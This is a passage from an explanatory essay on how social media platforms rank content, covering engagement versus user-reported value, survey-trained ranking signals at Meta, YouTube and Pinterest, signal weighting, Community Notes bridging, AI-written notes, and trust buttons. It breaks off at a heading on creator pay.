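A visit then has two parts. The user first watches 1/(1 − q) items on average with good reason, gaining v − W from each. After that, impulse keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items, each of which costs W and gives nothing back. So

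items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, and the platform gradually makes its content more tempting but no better.

| Chance that an item tempts the user onward (p) | Items watched per visit | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

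Watching doubles while the benefit to the user falls from 5 to 0. At 0.9, a visit would last 14 items and leave the user 4 worse off, so the user would stop coming.

Longer visits can also benefit users. If p stays at 0 and the platform instead raises q to 0.875 by offering material that keeps people interested for longer, the user again watches 8 items but gains 8 instead of 2. Someone looking only at the length of visits can't tell these two cases apart.

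A survey could show whether tempting content leaves users worse off, but only if the platform compares satisfaction between different versions of the feed. Comparing long and short visits to the same feed could mislead, because visits often run long when the user has more reason to be there. In the example with p at 0.75, by the paper's formulas, a visit of 10 items is worth about 2 on average and one of 20 items about 5. The user would therefore like the long visits more, even though less tempting content would make the same user better off.

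The model assumes that users know how a visit is likely to go and stay away when it isn't worth it. Real users may misjudge this and keep returning to a feed that leaves them worse off. In that case, even the loss of users would be a poor warning.

The gap can also arise when users have no inner conflict. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a platform that shows two items at a time to a user who picks whichever is better, or neither. Popular items are moderately good for everyone, while niche items are slightly bad for most people but wonderful for a few. If those few are rare enough, the platform gets the most clicks by always showing two popular items, so it never finds out who would have loved the niche ones.

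Click rates barely reflect the loss because a click counts the same however much the user enjoys the item. With the paper's numbers, showing two popular items gets a click about 84% of the time. Showing niche items to a niche fan would get a click almost every time, a gain of at most 16 percentage points, even though the fan's enjoyment might rise a hundredfold.

The proposed remedy is to show one item of each kind at first, then drop the niche one if the user's choices suggest they aren't a fan. The platform loses less engagement if it gives more weight to future visits. If it counts only the present visit, it loses 10.6% of engagement and users gain 29.3% in value. If it counts each visit 99% as much as the one before, it loses 0.12% of engagement and users gain 53.4% in value.

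The 53.4% relies on a strong assumption in the model, that fans enjoy a niche item more the rarer they are. If one user in a hundred is a fan, a niche item is worth 99 to that person, compared with 1 for a popular item. Nearly all the average gain therefore goes to a very small group, while everyone else is shown a few items they don't want. The more believable lesson is that a platform that plans ahead can try things out on users while losing few clicks.

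The two models call for different remedies. A platform should give clicks less weight if users watch on impulse, but it should experiment more if they have never been shown what they would love. Once it does, their clicks are good evidence. The Twitter audit fits the impulse model somewhat better, since an algorithm that selects for predicted engagement chose political tweets that users rated lower than the newest ones. This evidence is only indirect, because the researchers did not record whether participants engaged with those tweets. Replying to a post one disagrees with also isn't always impulsive. Someone who corrects a false claim about a vaccine may, on reflection, consider the time well spent and still not want ten more such claims the next day. That user has behaved consistently, and the platform was wrong to treat the reply as a request for more such claims.

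### Whether survey answers reflect what people want

All of this evidence depends on what people say, and a defender of engagement ranking could reply that the surveys are wrong. Participants in the Twitter audit were paid to consider about twenty tweets one by one, many of which they would normally have scrolled past. They may have tired of the questions, or been embarrassed to admit to a researcher that they enjoy a political fight.

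Fatigue is probably the least serious of these worries. Milli and colleagues shuffled the two lists together, so tired answers should have affected both about equally and made the difference between them harder to detect. The attention checks also removed about 15% of completed surveys.

The participants seem to have answered candidly, though embarrassment is harder to dismiss because it could lower the ratings of angry political tweets in particular, and the algorithm chose more of those. People trying to look fair-minded would surely have rejected attacks on their opponents as well, but ranking by the participants' answers left almost as many of those attacks in the feed as Twitter's algorithm had.

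The artificial setting remains a problem. People may react to a tweet differently when a survey makes them stop and look at it, and their experience of a feed may differ from the average of their reactions to its tweets, since one memorable post can affect a whole visit. The results did hold when the researchers counted only the first five tweets of each list instead of ten. But the survey measured people's considered judgment, so a platform that wants to know what they feel while scrolling should ask them during normal use.

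A better test is whether the answers predict what people do later. Participants in the industry workshop described in the previous section agreed that using item-level surveys in ranking can improve retention, which would be surprising if people answered only to be polite. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* provides further evidence from an experiment that compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with ones based on what they ideally wanted. People chose the ideal recommendations less often and enjoyed them less, yet they felt better off afterward and were more willing to pay for the service and use it again. People who say they are willing to return may not do so, so the claim still needs experiments that change people's real feeds and track them for months. If the result holds there, a platform that judged the two sets of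 recommendations by clicks, or even by enjoyment, would keep the one its users were less willing to come back to.

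## Ranking by what users say they value

To rank by users' considered judgment, a platform has to predict how each user would answer a survey question about each item. Jonathan Stray, a researcher at UC Berkeley, told Hendrix (2024) in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* that this takes the same technology platforms already use to predict clicks.

### From a few answers to a score for every video

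Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how the company does this for Reels, its short videos on Facebook:

1. Each day, the software picks some viewing sessions at random.
2. It shows the user one question, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", with answers from 1 to 5.
3. Staff convert the answers to yes or no, which removes some of the noise, and correct for the fact that some kinds of people respond less than others.
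4. They train a small model to predict a yes. Its inputs include the predictions that the main ranking system already makes about how the user will respond.
5. The model estimates the chance of a yes for each candidate video, and the ranking formula uses that estimate as one more input. Likely matches get a modest boost and unlikely ones move down.

Meta had previously used a simpler rule to infer interest. When the rule labeled a video a match, users agreed 48.3% of the time, compared with 63.2% for the model. The model also found 66.1% of the true matches, up from 45.4%, but it is still wrong about more than a third of the videos it labels as matches. In a live test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta says retention improved too, but it gives no figure and doesn't say how long the test ran.

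The model is partly a new way of combining engagement predictions, with the surveys determining how much each one counts. If two videos get the same clicks, likes and watch time from the same kinds of viewers, the model has little basis for ranking one above the other, even if viewers value one far more.

The wording of the question also matters. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) treats questionnaire answers as sparse but direct evidence of "true satisfaction", which is a convenient assumption for engineers. But Meta asks about interests, and someone who spends every evening watching videos about a faked moon landing could truthfully answer that the next one matches theirs.

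### The two videos again

In the invented example from the first section, video A brought 0.8 expected minutes per showing and 30% of its viewers called it worth their time. Video B brought 0.6 minutes and 70%. Suppose the platform predicts those shares correctly and ranks by

score = expected minutes + w × predicted share saying "worth my time"

A then scores 0.8 + 0.3w and B scores 0.6 + 0.7w. The two are equal when w is 0.5, and B ranks first at any higher weight. Putting B first reduces expected viewing by 0.2 minutes per showing, which costs the platform about $0.50 per thousand showings. A weight of 0.5 means the platform would give up half a minute of expected viewing to replace a video that nobody thought worthwhile with one that everybody did.

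A platform could also multiply the two numbers. YouTube says it measures "valued watchtime", which counts only time spent on videos that viewers rate four or five stars out of five. If satisfied and dissatisfied viewers watch for equally long, A gets 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 valued minutes per showing, and B gets 0.42.

Real predictions are much less certain. Suppose the model detects only a fifth of the difference between the videos and predicts 46% for A and 54% for B.

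| Ranking formula | A, correct prediction | B, correct prediction | A, weak prediction | B, weak prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes only | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Minutes + 1 × share | 1.10 | 1.30 | 1.26 | 1.14 |
| Minutes + 3 × share | 1.70 | 2.70 | 2.18 | 2.22 |
| Minutes × share | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.32 |

With weak predictions, A ranks first again under multiplication and under a weight of 1. B wins only if the weight exceeds 2.5. A platform could raise the weight, but a high weight ranks some videos too high when the predictions are good. For example, a third video might get clicks from only one person in a hundred, hold them for ten minutes, and be worthwhile to 90% of them. At a weight of 3 and with correct predictions, it scores 0.1 + 2.7, or 2.8, and beats B. Yet it would satisfy only 9 people per thousand showings, compared with 42 for B.

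### How much weight a noisy signal deserves

Staff often want to find the weights that maximize long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues report that there is no consensus on how to do it. Experiments give trustworthy answers, but each combination of weights needs a large, long test, so a company can try only a few. Records of past use are plentiful, but people who comment a lot differ from other users in many other ways, so it is hard to tell from the records whether commenting itself affects retention. In practice, staff choose weights using short experiments, surveys and their own judgment.

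Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, worked out what the weights should be in a simple case. A platform has two items, and the user would, on reflection, value one more than the other. The platform predicts several behaviors for each item. Two properties of a behavior matter to the user:

- Its value-faithfulness, VF, is how much more the user tends to do it with the better item than with the worse one.
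- Its variance, σ², is how much random error there is in the platform's prediction of it.

If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the chance that the better item ranks first is

P = Φ( Σ wⱼVFⱼ / √(2 Σ wⱼ²σⱼ²) )

where Φ is the share of a standard normal curve lying below the given value. The numerator is the average lead of the better item, and the denominator is the typical size of the error in that lead. The best weights make the ratio as large as possible, which happens when

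wⱼ is proportional to VFⱼ / σⱼ²

For example, suppose clicks have a faithfulness of 1 and a variance of 1, and predicted survey answers have a faithfulness of 4 and a variance of 16.

| Weight on clicks : weight on survey | Chance that the better item ranks first |
|---|---|
| Clicks only | 76% |
| Survey only | 76% |
| 1 : 4, in proportion to faithfulness | 77% |
| 4 : 1, the best weights | 84% |

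The survey is four times as faithful as clicks but should get only a quarter of the weight, because its predictions are so noisy. So a small weight on surveys doesn't prove that a company cares little about its users' judgment. The company can reduce the noise by collecting more answers. If that cut the variance from 16 to 4, the survey should get as much weight as clicks.

The model also covers two creators who try to game the ranking. They can increase any user behavior without improving the item, though some behaviors are harder to fake than others. In the model, this doesn't harm users. Faking a given behavior is equally hard for both creators, so they put in the same effort, their efforts cancel out, and the better item ranks first as often as before. Only the creators lose, because they spend effort keeping up with each other. They would therefore benefit if the ranking gave more weight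 to behaviors that are hard to fake.

Gaming can still harm users despite this result. A publisher with no reputation to protect can write misleading headlines more easily than a careful one can, and then their efforts to game the ranking no longer cancel out. Viewers clearly suffered when YouTube ranked by views, which is consistent with Goodhart's law. The result also changes if creators respond to the weights by making better things, as a platform presumably hopes they will when it rewards survey answers.

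Milli, Pierson and Garg tried their formula on a data set of about 70 million web links that people had shared on Facebook. They took a "love" reaction as the standard of value and judged the other reactions by their correlation with it. They set the weights from one month's data, used them to rank the next month's most-viewed links, and repeated this through 2017. Their weights produced more value by the "love" standard than Facebook's, which counted every emoji reaction, including the angry one, as five likes. The new weights also did better than weights based on faithfulness alone. Their top links contained less misinformation and came from better sources, although the formula included no measure of either.

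This was a calculation on old data, so it can't show how users or publishers would have reacted to the new ranking. "Love" is also a debatable standard, since people may value an article about a famine without clicking a heart. And a behavior can reflect what users value better for some subjects than for others. In 2021, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts. Cunningham and colleagues describe a workshop where two other companies said they also ranked political and health content differently from other content.

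### What the companies' own experiments found

Cunningham and colleagues are more confident about quality scores than about surveys. A quality score rates an item the same way for every viewer, for example by how likely it is to be clickbait. Facebook kept a random group of users on a version of the feed with fewer of these scores in its formula. After a month, the group saw about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years it was less active than they were. YouTube saw a similar but faster reversal when it ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it was higher than among users without the change. A company that judged either change by a two-week test would probably have chosen the version that did worse in the long run.

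The workshop produced less evidence on surveys. Several companies said that at least one of their models for predicting survey answers correlated with long-term retention. Other models didn't, and the result depended on the wording of the question and how the company measured retention. In early 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence about this relationship. They also found little evidence on whether explaining recommendations helps retain users, or whether companies could use surveys about people's lives in general to steer a feed toward well-being.

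In a 15-day test in 2020, whose results were leaked, Facebook used predicted answers to a "worth your time" survey question when ranking political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. This is encouraging, since users sometimes rate misinformation as worth their time. The drop suggests that they do so less often than they click on it, but most views of misinformation remained.

It is unclear how widely platforms use surveys in this way. Five of the seven companies at the workshop did, but companies that send staff to a workshop on alternatives to engagement are probably keener on surveys than most. *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the practice as "far from pervasive". The institute found that many platforms use surveys to gauge general sentiment but not to rank, because the answers are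 noisy and the questions annoy people. Ravi Iyer, a former Meta employee, told Hendrix that engagement still dominates the formula even at companies that do use surveys to rank.

### Asking people whether they will come back

Meta's researchers have since published some of the missing evidence. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen et al., 2026) compared three survey questions on a large video platform in 18 countries. The researchers' own question asked how likely users were to come back to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen, and received 63,708 answers. The other two asked whether the video matched the user's interests and whether it was worth their time. Each question appeared right after a randomly chosen video, including videos the user had skipped.

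The researchers also tried to predict who would come back the next day. Their basic model used 28 days of each person's engagement, that day's activity, the person's response to the video, and details such as age group. They then added the answers to one question at a time.

| Information in the model | Correct predictions, all users | Correct predictions, users with little history |
|---|---|---|
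| Engagement and background only | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Plus "worth your time" | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Plus "match your interests" | 78.2% | 73.1% |
| Plus "likely to return" | 83.0% | 76.0% |

Only the question about returning helped. For people with little history, an answer of "very likely" predicted their return better than any like, share or comment did. This is not very surprising, since the question asked about returning directly. It is more interesting that the "worth your time" question, which is closer to considered judgment, added nothing to what people's behavior already showed.

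For the live test, the researchers trained a model to predict the answer for every user and video. Let p be the predicted chance that someone would say "likely" or "very likely". The platform then adjusted its usual score as follows:

- If p was above 0.76, it added a fixed bonus.
- If p was below 0.38, it subtracted a penalty proportional to 0.38 − p.
- In between, it left the score alone, because the prediction was too uncertain.

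After 14 days, users with the new ranking differed from the rest in these ways:

| Measure | Change | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030% | ±0.026 |
| Rate of likes | +0.169% | ±0.100 |
| Rate of skipping | −0.188% | ±0.085 |
| Reported content | −1.36% | ±0.11 |
| "Not interested" responses | −2.6% | ±1.3 |

The first line is an increase of three sessions per 10,000, and the true figure could be close to zero. The fall in reports and "not interested" responses is larger and, for reports, much more certain. So the new ranking made the feed somewhat less objectionable without visibly reducing engagement.

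The gain in visits may be so small partly because the live system used predicted answers, while the earlier comparison used real ones. Bakhshi and colleagues stress that the real answers had little in common with engagement, so a model that predicts them largely from engagement could easily lose much of what made them useful. The researchers also acknowledge that two weeks is too short to establish long-term value, and Facebook's experience with quality scores shows that an effect can change direction after a month.

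### What YouTube and Pinterest say they do

The evidence from other companies comes mostly from their own descriptions. A spokeswoman quoted by Fortune (2019) said that YouTube changed its recommendations in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction". YouTube says it asks viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, asks them why if the rating is high or low, and trains a model to predict everyone else's answers. It keeps some answers out of the training to check the predictions. It also adjusts how much other signals count for each person, so if someone shares every video, including the ones they rate one star, their shares count for little.

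An early Arab News report said the software promoted videos that people would rank among the best they had watched recently. That standard should separate good videos from tolerable ones better than "worth your time" does. YouTube's help pages still list survey responses among its signals, and they list "satisfaction" alongside whether people choose a video and keep watching. But neither its blog post nor these pages disclose how accurate the predicted answers are or how much weight they get, so outsiders can't tell whether the predictions often change the order of a feed.

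Pinterest, where people collect images and ideas, emphasizes deliberate actions. Its *A better internet is possible* explains that saving an idea is one of the signals that determine what users see first. According to Social Media Today, Pinterest's chief executive, Bill Ready, has warned that ranking can otherwise favor the "car crash we can't look away from". Pinterest's approach fits the workshop's finding that actions requiring effort or intent, such as bookmarking an item or writing a long comment, tend to be better signs of retention than quick ones. However, a save is still a form of engagement, and people often save things they never use, such as recipes they don't cook.

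Pinterest also asks users how inspiring and relevant they find its recommendations. The Knight-Georgetown Institute reports that Pinterest uses the answers to evaluate new models before launch and to diagnose problems. This is a sensible use of scarce answers, since comparing two models requires only an average for each. Pinterest has also gone beyond evaluation and trained a model on users' ratings to predict the visual quality of images, according to a summary in thenote.app's *Improving Quality of Recommended Content through Pinner Surveys*. This may well make the feed more attractive, but the visual quality of an image doesn't show whether its claims are true.

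### Why few people use the controls

Users could tell the platform what they want through controls, such as a "not interested" button or a setting that mutes a topic, without waiting for a survey. Stray told Hendrix that only 1% or 2% of people use such controls.

An internal Meta document that Cunningham and colleagues cite suggests that the rest may still care. When Instagram-style like counts were visible by default, only 0.72% of users hid them. When Meta hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden. This difference suggests that many people accept whatever the company has chosen. But about two-thirds turned the counts back on, so people will also change a setting if the default bothers them enough.

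The effort a control requires also affects whether people use it. Young users told Meta that trying to change their notification settings was "overwhelming", and most platforms keep such options in menus that people seldom open. One company at the workshop increased the use of a control by up to ten times by displaying it on each item.

Feedback that few users give can still improve everyone's feed, because a platform can train a model on it, as it does with survey answers. Facebook trained a model to predict when people would dismiss a post by clicking the small X in its corner. When it added the prediction to the ranking, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3% and viral inflammatory content fell by 8% to 10%. Unlike survey respondents, though, the people who click the X are self-selected, and some click it to bury posts they oppose.

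### Letting users choose the values in their feed

Muting topics one by one is tedious. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) tested a broader control in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*. GPT-4o, a language model, scored each post from 0 to 6 on how strongly it expressed each of the 19 basic values from the study of X described in the previous section. Users set a weight from −1 to 1 for each value, and the software multiplied each score by its weight and added the results. If a user set caring to 1 and wealth to −0.5, a post that scored 4 for caring and 2 for wealth would get 4 × 1 − 2 × 0.5, or 3.

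The language model rated values reasonably well. On 4,562 posts that people had already rated, its scores differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, while a typical human rater's scores differed by 1.07.

The researchers then tested whether people could recognize a feed ranked by their values. In the first experiment, 141 users of X saw two feeds side by side, one in X's own order and one ranked by a single value they held strongly. They identified the feed ranked by their value 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the second, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. They recognized their feed 72.6% of the time if they had moved one slider, but only 61.5% if they had moved more than one. Some of those given all 19 sliders complained of too many options. A control detailed enough to express someone's values may therefore be too complicated for them to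 tell whether it is working.

The feeds people built ordered posts almost independently of X's ranking, with an average rank correlation of 0.06. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. The correlation alone can't support that claim, because shuffling the posts at random would also give a correlation near zero. It does show that sliders like these would change the feed a lot.

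The experiments didn't test whether people would like that change enough to keep it. Participants' slider settings had an average correlation of only 0.39 with the personal values they reported on a questionnaire, so a platform shouldn't assume that people want a feed full of the values they hold. All the posts also came from X's "For You" feed, so the engagement algorithm had already selected them before they were reranked.

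### Which surveys a company keeps

Companies tend to adopt a survey when it helps retention. Meta judged its model of users' interests by whether people came back, and reports that every use of the model passed that test. Bakhshi and colleagues designed their question to predict whether users would return, and presented its advantage over "worth your time" as a reason to use it. If a company tries ten questions and keeps the ones that raise retention, users' judgment will shape the feed only where following it also brings them back. The company would probably drop a question that helped people find what they needed and leave.

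Users still benefit when a company pursues retention. People leave feeds that annoy them, so the company has a reason to find out what annoys them, and the fall in reported content suggests that Meta's question helped. Retention is also a better goal than the number of minutes people watch in a given week.

The two-video example shows that a survey can be part of the formula without changing the ranking. B pays for itself only if each extra satisfied viewer brings in a little over four cents of later business. A company that estimates three cents will keep w below 0.5. It can truthfully say that it ranks by what users value while still putting A at the top of the feed. Neither of Meta's accounts describes the company keeping a survey signal that made people visit less. Such a case would be much better evidence that Meta valued users' answers for their own sake.

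## Rewarding accurate content and its makers

Surveys can help a platform demote clickbait, but viewers who enjoy a film arguing that the Earth is flat won't report that its claims are false. To reward accuracy, a platform needs judgments about the claims or the people making them. It then has to use those judgments to decide rewards, such as a higher place in the feed or a larger payment.

### Rating the source instead of the claim

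Platforms can't check every post, but they can rate the publishers behind many of them. Facebook gave publishers a secret "news ecosystem quality" score, based on signals about the quality of their journalism. The score usually had little influence on the feed. A few days after the US election of November 2020, as false claims about the result spread, Mark Zuckerberg agreed to give the score more weight, according to a New York Times report quoted by Gizmodo. As with predicted survey answers, a quality score with a small weight can be part of the ranking formula for years without changing the order of many posts.

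The boost was one of Facebook's emergency "break glass" measures. According to Courthouse News, a study in *Science* found that 63 such changes together cut views of misinformation by at least 24%, and that Facebook went back to its earlier algorithm in March 2021. The 24% figure doesn't show how much the source score contributed.

Media Matters, a left-leaning campaign group, argued that the boost had failed because right-leaning pages kept their usual engagement in the 20 days after the election. But a page's politics are a poor measure of its accuracy, and Facebook could have demoted the least reliable right-leaning pages while other right-leaning pages gained engagement.

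Facebook later showed people less news, which makes a bonus for good journalism worth less. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) found this decline using nearly 7.9 billion reactions to publishers' posts as a stand-in for views.

YouTube began recommending fewer borderline videos in 2019, and it promotes sources it considers authoritative on subjects such as news and health. Goodrow explained in a 2021 post that human evaluators follow public guidelines to judge qualities such as the reputation of the speaker and the channel, and that software learns from their ratings to score other videos. He reported a 70% fall in US watch time on borderline videos recommended from channels people didn't subscribe to. YouTube itself decided what counted as borderline and measured the fall, and the figure excludes viewing that began with a search or a subscription.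 It is also too old to show how firmly YouTube applies the policy in 2026.

Source ratings work immediately, even on claims nobody has checked. But they also boost a good newspaper's mistakes and do nothing for a careful newcomer, and if the scores are secret, a demoted publisher can't contest them. One alternative is to let the public rate sources. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which Americans on both political sides largely agreed about which news sources were good, even after learning that their ratings might affect what feeds showed.

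### How Community Notes looks for agreement

Twitter, where Wojcik and colleagues worked, used crowds to judge individual corrections instead of sources. Community Notes, which began in 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch, lets users propose a short note on a misleading post. Other users rate the note, and everyone sees it if the software labels it helpful.

Counting votes would let the larger political side decide. Twitter's first rule had this weakness, since it approved a note when at least 84% of its ratings were helpful. The replacement uses bridging, which means favoring content that people who usually disagree both rate well. It predicts each rating as

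rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. The overall mean, μ, reflects how readily raters call notes helpful. The rater term, iᵤ, is higher for people who like most notes. The rater's viewpoint is fᵤ and the note's is fₙ, and their product is positive when the viewpoints match and negative when they clash. The note term, iₙ, is the helpfulness that the other terms don't explain, and X uses it to decide whether to publish the note.

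The software finds the viewpoint values that best reproduce people's past ratings, without asking about anyone's politics. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) explains that, in practice, negative values go with left-leaning rating patterns and positive values with right-leaning ones.

Suppose the mean is 0.5, the rater terms are zero, and a note has two raters with viewpoints of +1 and −1. If only the first finds it helpful, then

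0.5 + iₙ + fₙ = 1

0.5 + iₙ − fₙ = 0

Adding the equations gives a note term of 0, so the note's viewpoint is 0.5. In the formula, the helpful rating is due entirely to political agreement. If both raters find the note helpful, both equations equal 1, so the note term is 0.5 and the viewpoint is 0.

X publishes a note when its note term is at least 0.4 and its viewpoint lies between −0.5 and 0.5, according to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026). Only the note that both raters liked passes. More raters on one side wouldn't change this. If ninety people at +1 liked the one-sided note and ten at −1 didn't, the note would pass the old 84% rule, but its note term would still be 0.

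Two ratings wouldn't be enough in practice, because the software pulls note terms toward zero until it has more evidence. From Laprevotte's analysis, the term is roughly

iₙ = r × k / (k + 9)

where k is the number of ratings and r is what remains of the average rating after subtracting the other terms. The note that both raters liked has an r of 0.5, so two ratings give it a term of only 0.09. It would need 36 equally favorable ratings to reach 0.4. Real notes can pass with fewer, partly because a helpful rating from someone hard to please leaves a larger remainder. X's own staff put the effective minimum at ten in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026).

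This caution keeps many good notes off the site. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that had met every requirement of the main formula except the score of 0.4. About a third would eventually pass if they kept getting ratings like the ones they already had. Many never pass because people stop rating them. Among the older notes in this group, 44% got no more ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

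### Accurate notes that arrive late

Notes change what people believe. In an April 2022 survey of Twitter users, Wojcik and colleagues found that people who saw a misleading tweet with a note chosen by the algorithm were about 26% less likely to agree with the tweet than people who saw it alone. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans. In an earlier round the figure was 41%, but Twitter used that round to choose among several algorithms, and the best result in such a comparison often overstates the true effect. Every tweet in the survey was potentially misleading, so the results can't show whether people became more discerning or just more suspicious.

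The notes also seem to be accurate, at least on COVID-19 and vaccines. Miller and colleagues cite research that found 97% of a sample of notes on these topics entirely accurate. They also cite estimates that a note reduces further reposting by 46% or a post's spread by 62%.

Most misleading posts never display a note. Laprevotte reports that X publishes 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post, and cites research showing that about 80% of a post's engagement has usually happened before its note appears. In another study that Laprevotte cites, 91% of posts with a proposed note never displayed one.

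These figures allow a rough estimate of the overall effect. If a note halves the last fifth of a post's reposts, the post gets 10% fewer in total. If only 9% of posts with proposed notes display one, reposts of the whole group fall by about 0.9%. This estimate assumes that posts with published notes spread about as widely as the others, but it fits the finding, also cited by Laprevotte, that the rollout of notes only modestly reduced overall engagement with misinformation.

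Notes take time to write and rate. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median wait of 10.4 hours for the first note and another 7.2 hours for ratings to produce a verdict. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) found that 99.4% of 1,841 misleading posts had a comment disputing or checking the claim before anyone created the official note. A platform could slow a post's spread when such comments appear, but anyone with an account could then hold back a rival's post by commenting on it.

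Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are at least as strong as those of five notes X has already published. The comparison uses eight measures, covering support, opposition, the number of raters and the number of strongly partisan raters on each side. In a replay of X's data from November 2025 to August 2026, adding this rule to X's system increased the number of published notes by 39%. Randomly sampled users rated the extra notes helpful 86% of the time, compared with 91% for X's notes as a whole. For notes that both systems published, the new rule was faster by a median of only 0.9 hours, so it would increase coverage more than it would reduce delay.

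### Letting AI write the notes

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI programs that propose Community Notes. Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes reaching helpful status each day has since risen by 86%. In June 2026, X's own AI writer produced 52% of the notes that reached helpful status, while its notes received 22% of the ratings. AI wrote the only helpful notes on 42% of the posts that had any. Human raters still decide which notes X publishes.

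An independent test had more mixed results. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Politically moderate raters were about ten percentage points more likely to find the AI notes helpful than the human ones, and the advantage was smaller among right-leaning raters. But X published 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. One reason was that X showed posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, so the AI notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings.

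More notes won't necessarily mean more corrections where people most need them. X's AI writer looks for posts where a note is likely to win approval, and deletes notes that are doing badly. This saves raters' time but steers the writer away from subjects on which the two sides won't agree. Raters may also be careless. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) warns that their aversion to effort could undermine the program. If raters don't open the links, a fluent note with a mistake could pass as easily as a correct one, and neither AI study shows how often that happens.

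### Notes without a penalty at Meta

Meta announced in January 2025 that it would replace professional fact-checkers in the United States with Community Notes. In September 2025, the company said it had published 6% of more than 15,000 proposed notes, according to Engadget's *Meta asks the Oversight Board to weigh in (a little)*. A year later, Meta was still publishing notes only in the United States but was testing the system in 16 Latin American countries, according to its *Community Notes* page.

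Meta's notes inform readers without affecting how posts are ranked. The company says a note carries no penalty and doesn't limit how widely a post can spread. It keeps ads away from posts with notes, which might cost some authors money, but it presents this as a matter for advertisers. A false post that draws a large audience on Facebook can therefore keep its place in the feed after a note corrects it.

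The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, had "serious doubts" that community notes could deal with harmful misinformation, because Meta publishes so few and takes so long. Its *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026) advised against introducing them in countries at war or in crisis. Meta replied in June 2026 that it would follow the Board's advice on criteria for expansion "in part".

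### Trust buttons and payments for accuracy

People who post on social media also seek approval, but a like can mean "I agree" or "this is funny" as easily as "this is true". In *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms to halt the spread of misinformation*, Globig, Holtz and colleagues (2023) tested whether "trust" and "distrust" buttons would reward accuracy better.

They first showed 106 Americans 100 posts from a fact-checking site, half of them true. Participants could react with "like", "dislike", "trust" or "distrust". They used "trust" more often for true posts than for false ones, by 9.9 percentage points, and "like" by 6 points. They used "distrust" more often for false posts, by 15.6 points, and "dislike" by 3.4 points.

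New participants then chose which posts to share on a simulated platform. Some saw how many people had trusted or distrusted each post they shared, some saw likes or dislikes, and some saw no reactions. Participants believed the reactions were live, though the researchers had taken them from the first experiment. In one experiment, 288 people each saw at most one kind of reaction. In the next, 391 people each saw either both the positive and negative counts or neither.

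Globig and colleagues report the overall sharing rate and the gap between true and false posts. Since half the posts were true, these give approximate rates for each kind:

| Feedback | One count: true posts shared | One count: false posts shared | Both counts: true posts shared | Both counts: false posts shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 24% | 26% | 25% |
| Likes or dislikes | 38% | 30% | 33% | 28% |
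| Trust or distrust | 41% | 23% | 41% | 31% |

Trust feedback widened the gap between the sharing of true and false posts in both experiments. With one count, this was partly because people shared fewer false posts than they did with likes. With both counts, people shared more of everything, and the sharing of false posts rose from 28% to 31%. Globig and colleagues present their results as a way to reduce the spread of misinformation without reducing engagement, but in the second experiment the mix of shared posts improved without a drop in misinformation.

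To find out why people chose better, the researchers fitted a model in which a person gathers evidence until it favors sharing or skipping. Trust feedback made people give more weight to evidence for the accurate choice, but it didn't make them wait for more evidence than likes did. In three of the four experiments that tested this, trust feedback also improved people's later judgments of which posts were true, but only slightly. In one, the average error fell from 50.6 to 47.2 on a 100-point scale.

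The participants had no followers to please or opponents to punish. On a real platform, people could click "distrust" on anything from the other party, which would make the button little more informative than "dislike". Bridging could help too, if the platform counted trust only when it came from people who usually disagree.

Money can also make people more careful. Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, paid Americans for correctly judging political headlines. Payment reduced partisan bias by about 30%, mostly because people became more willing to believe true news that suited the other side. When the researchers instead rewarded people for spotting headlines that their political allies would like, accuracy fell, and likes on social media may well have a similar effect.

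However, paying people doesn't give them knowledge they lack. Participants in Guigon and colleagues' study earned money for accuracy too, but did no better than chance on ambiguous news. A platform would also need to know the right answers before it could pay people for their judgments.

### Creator pay that depends on notes

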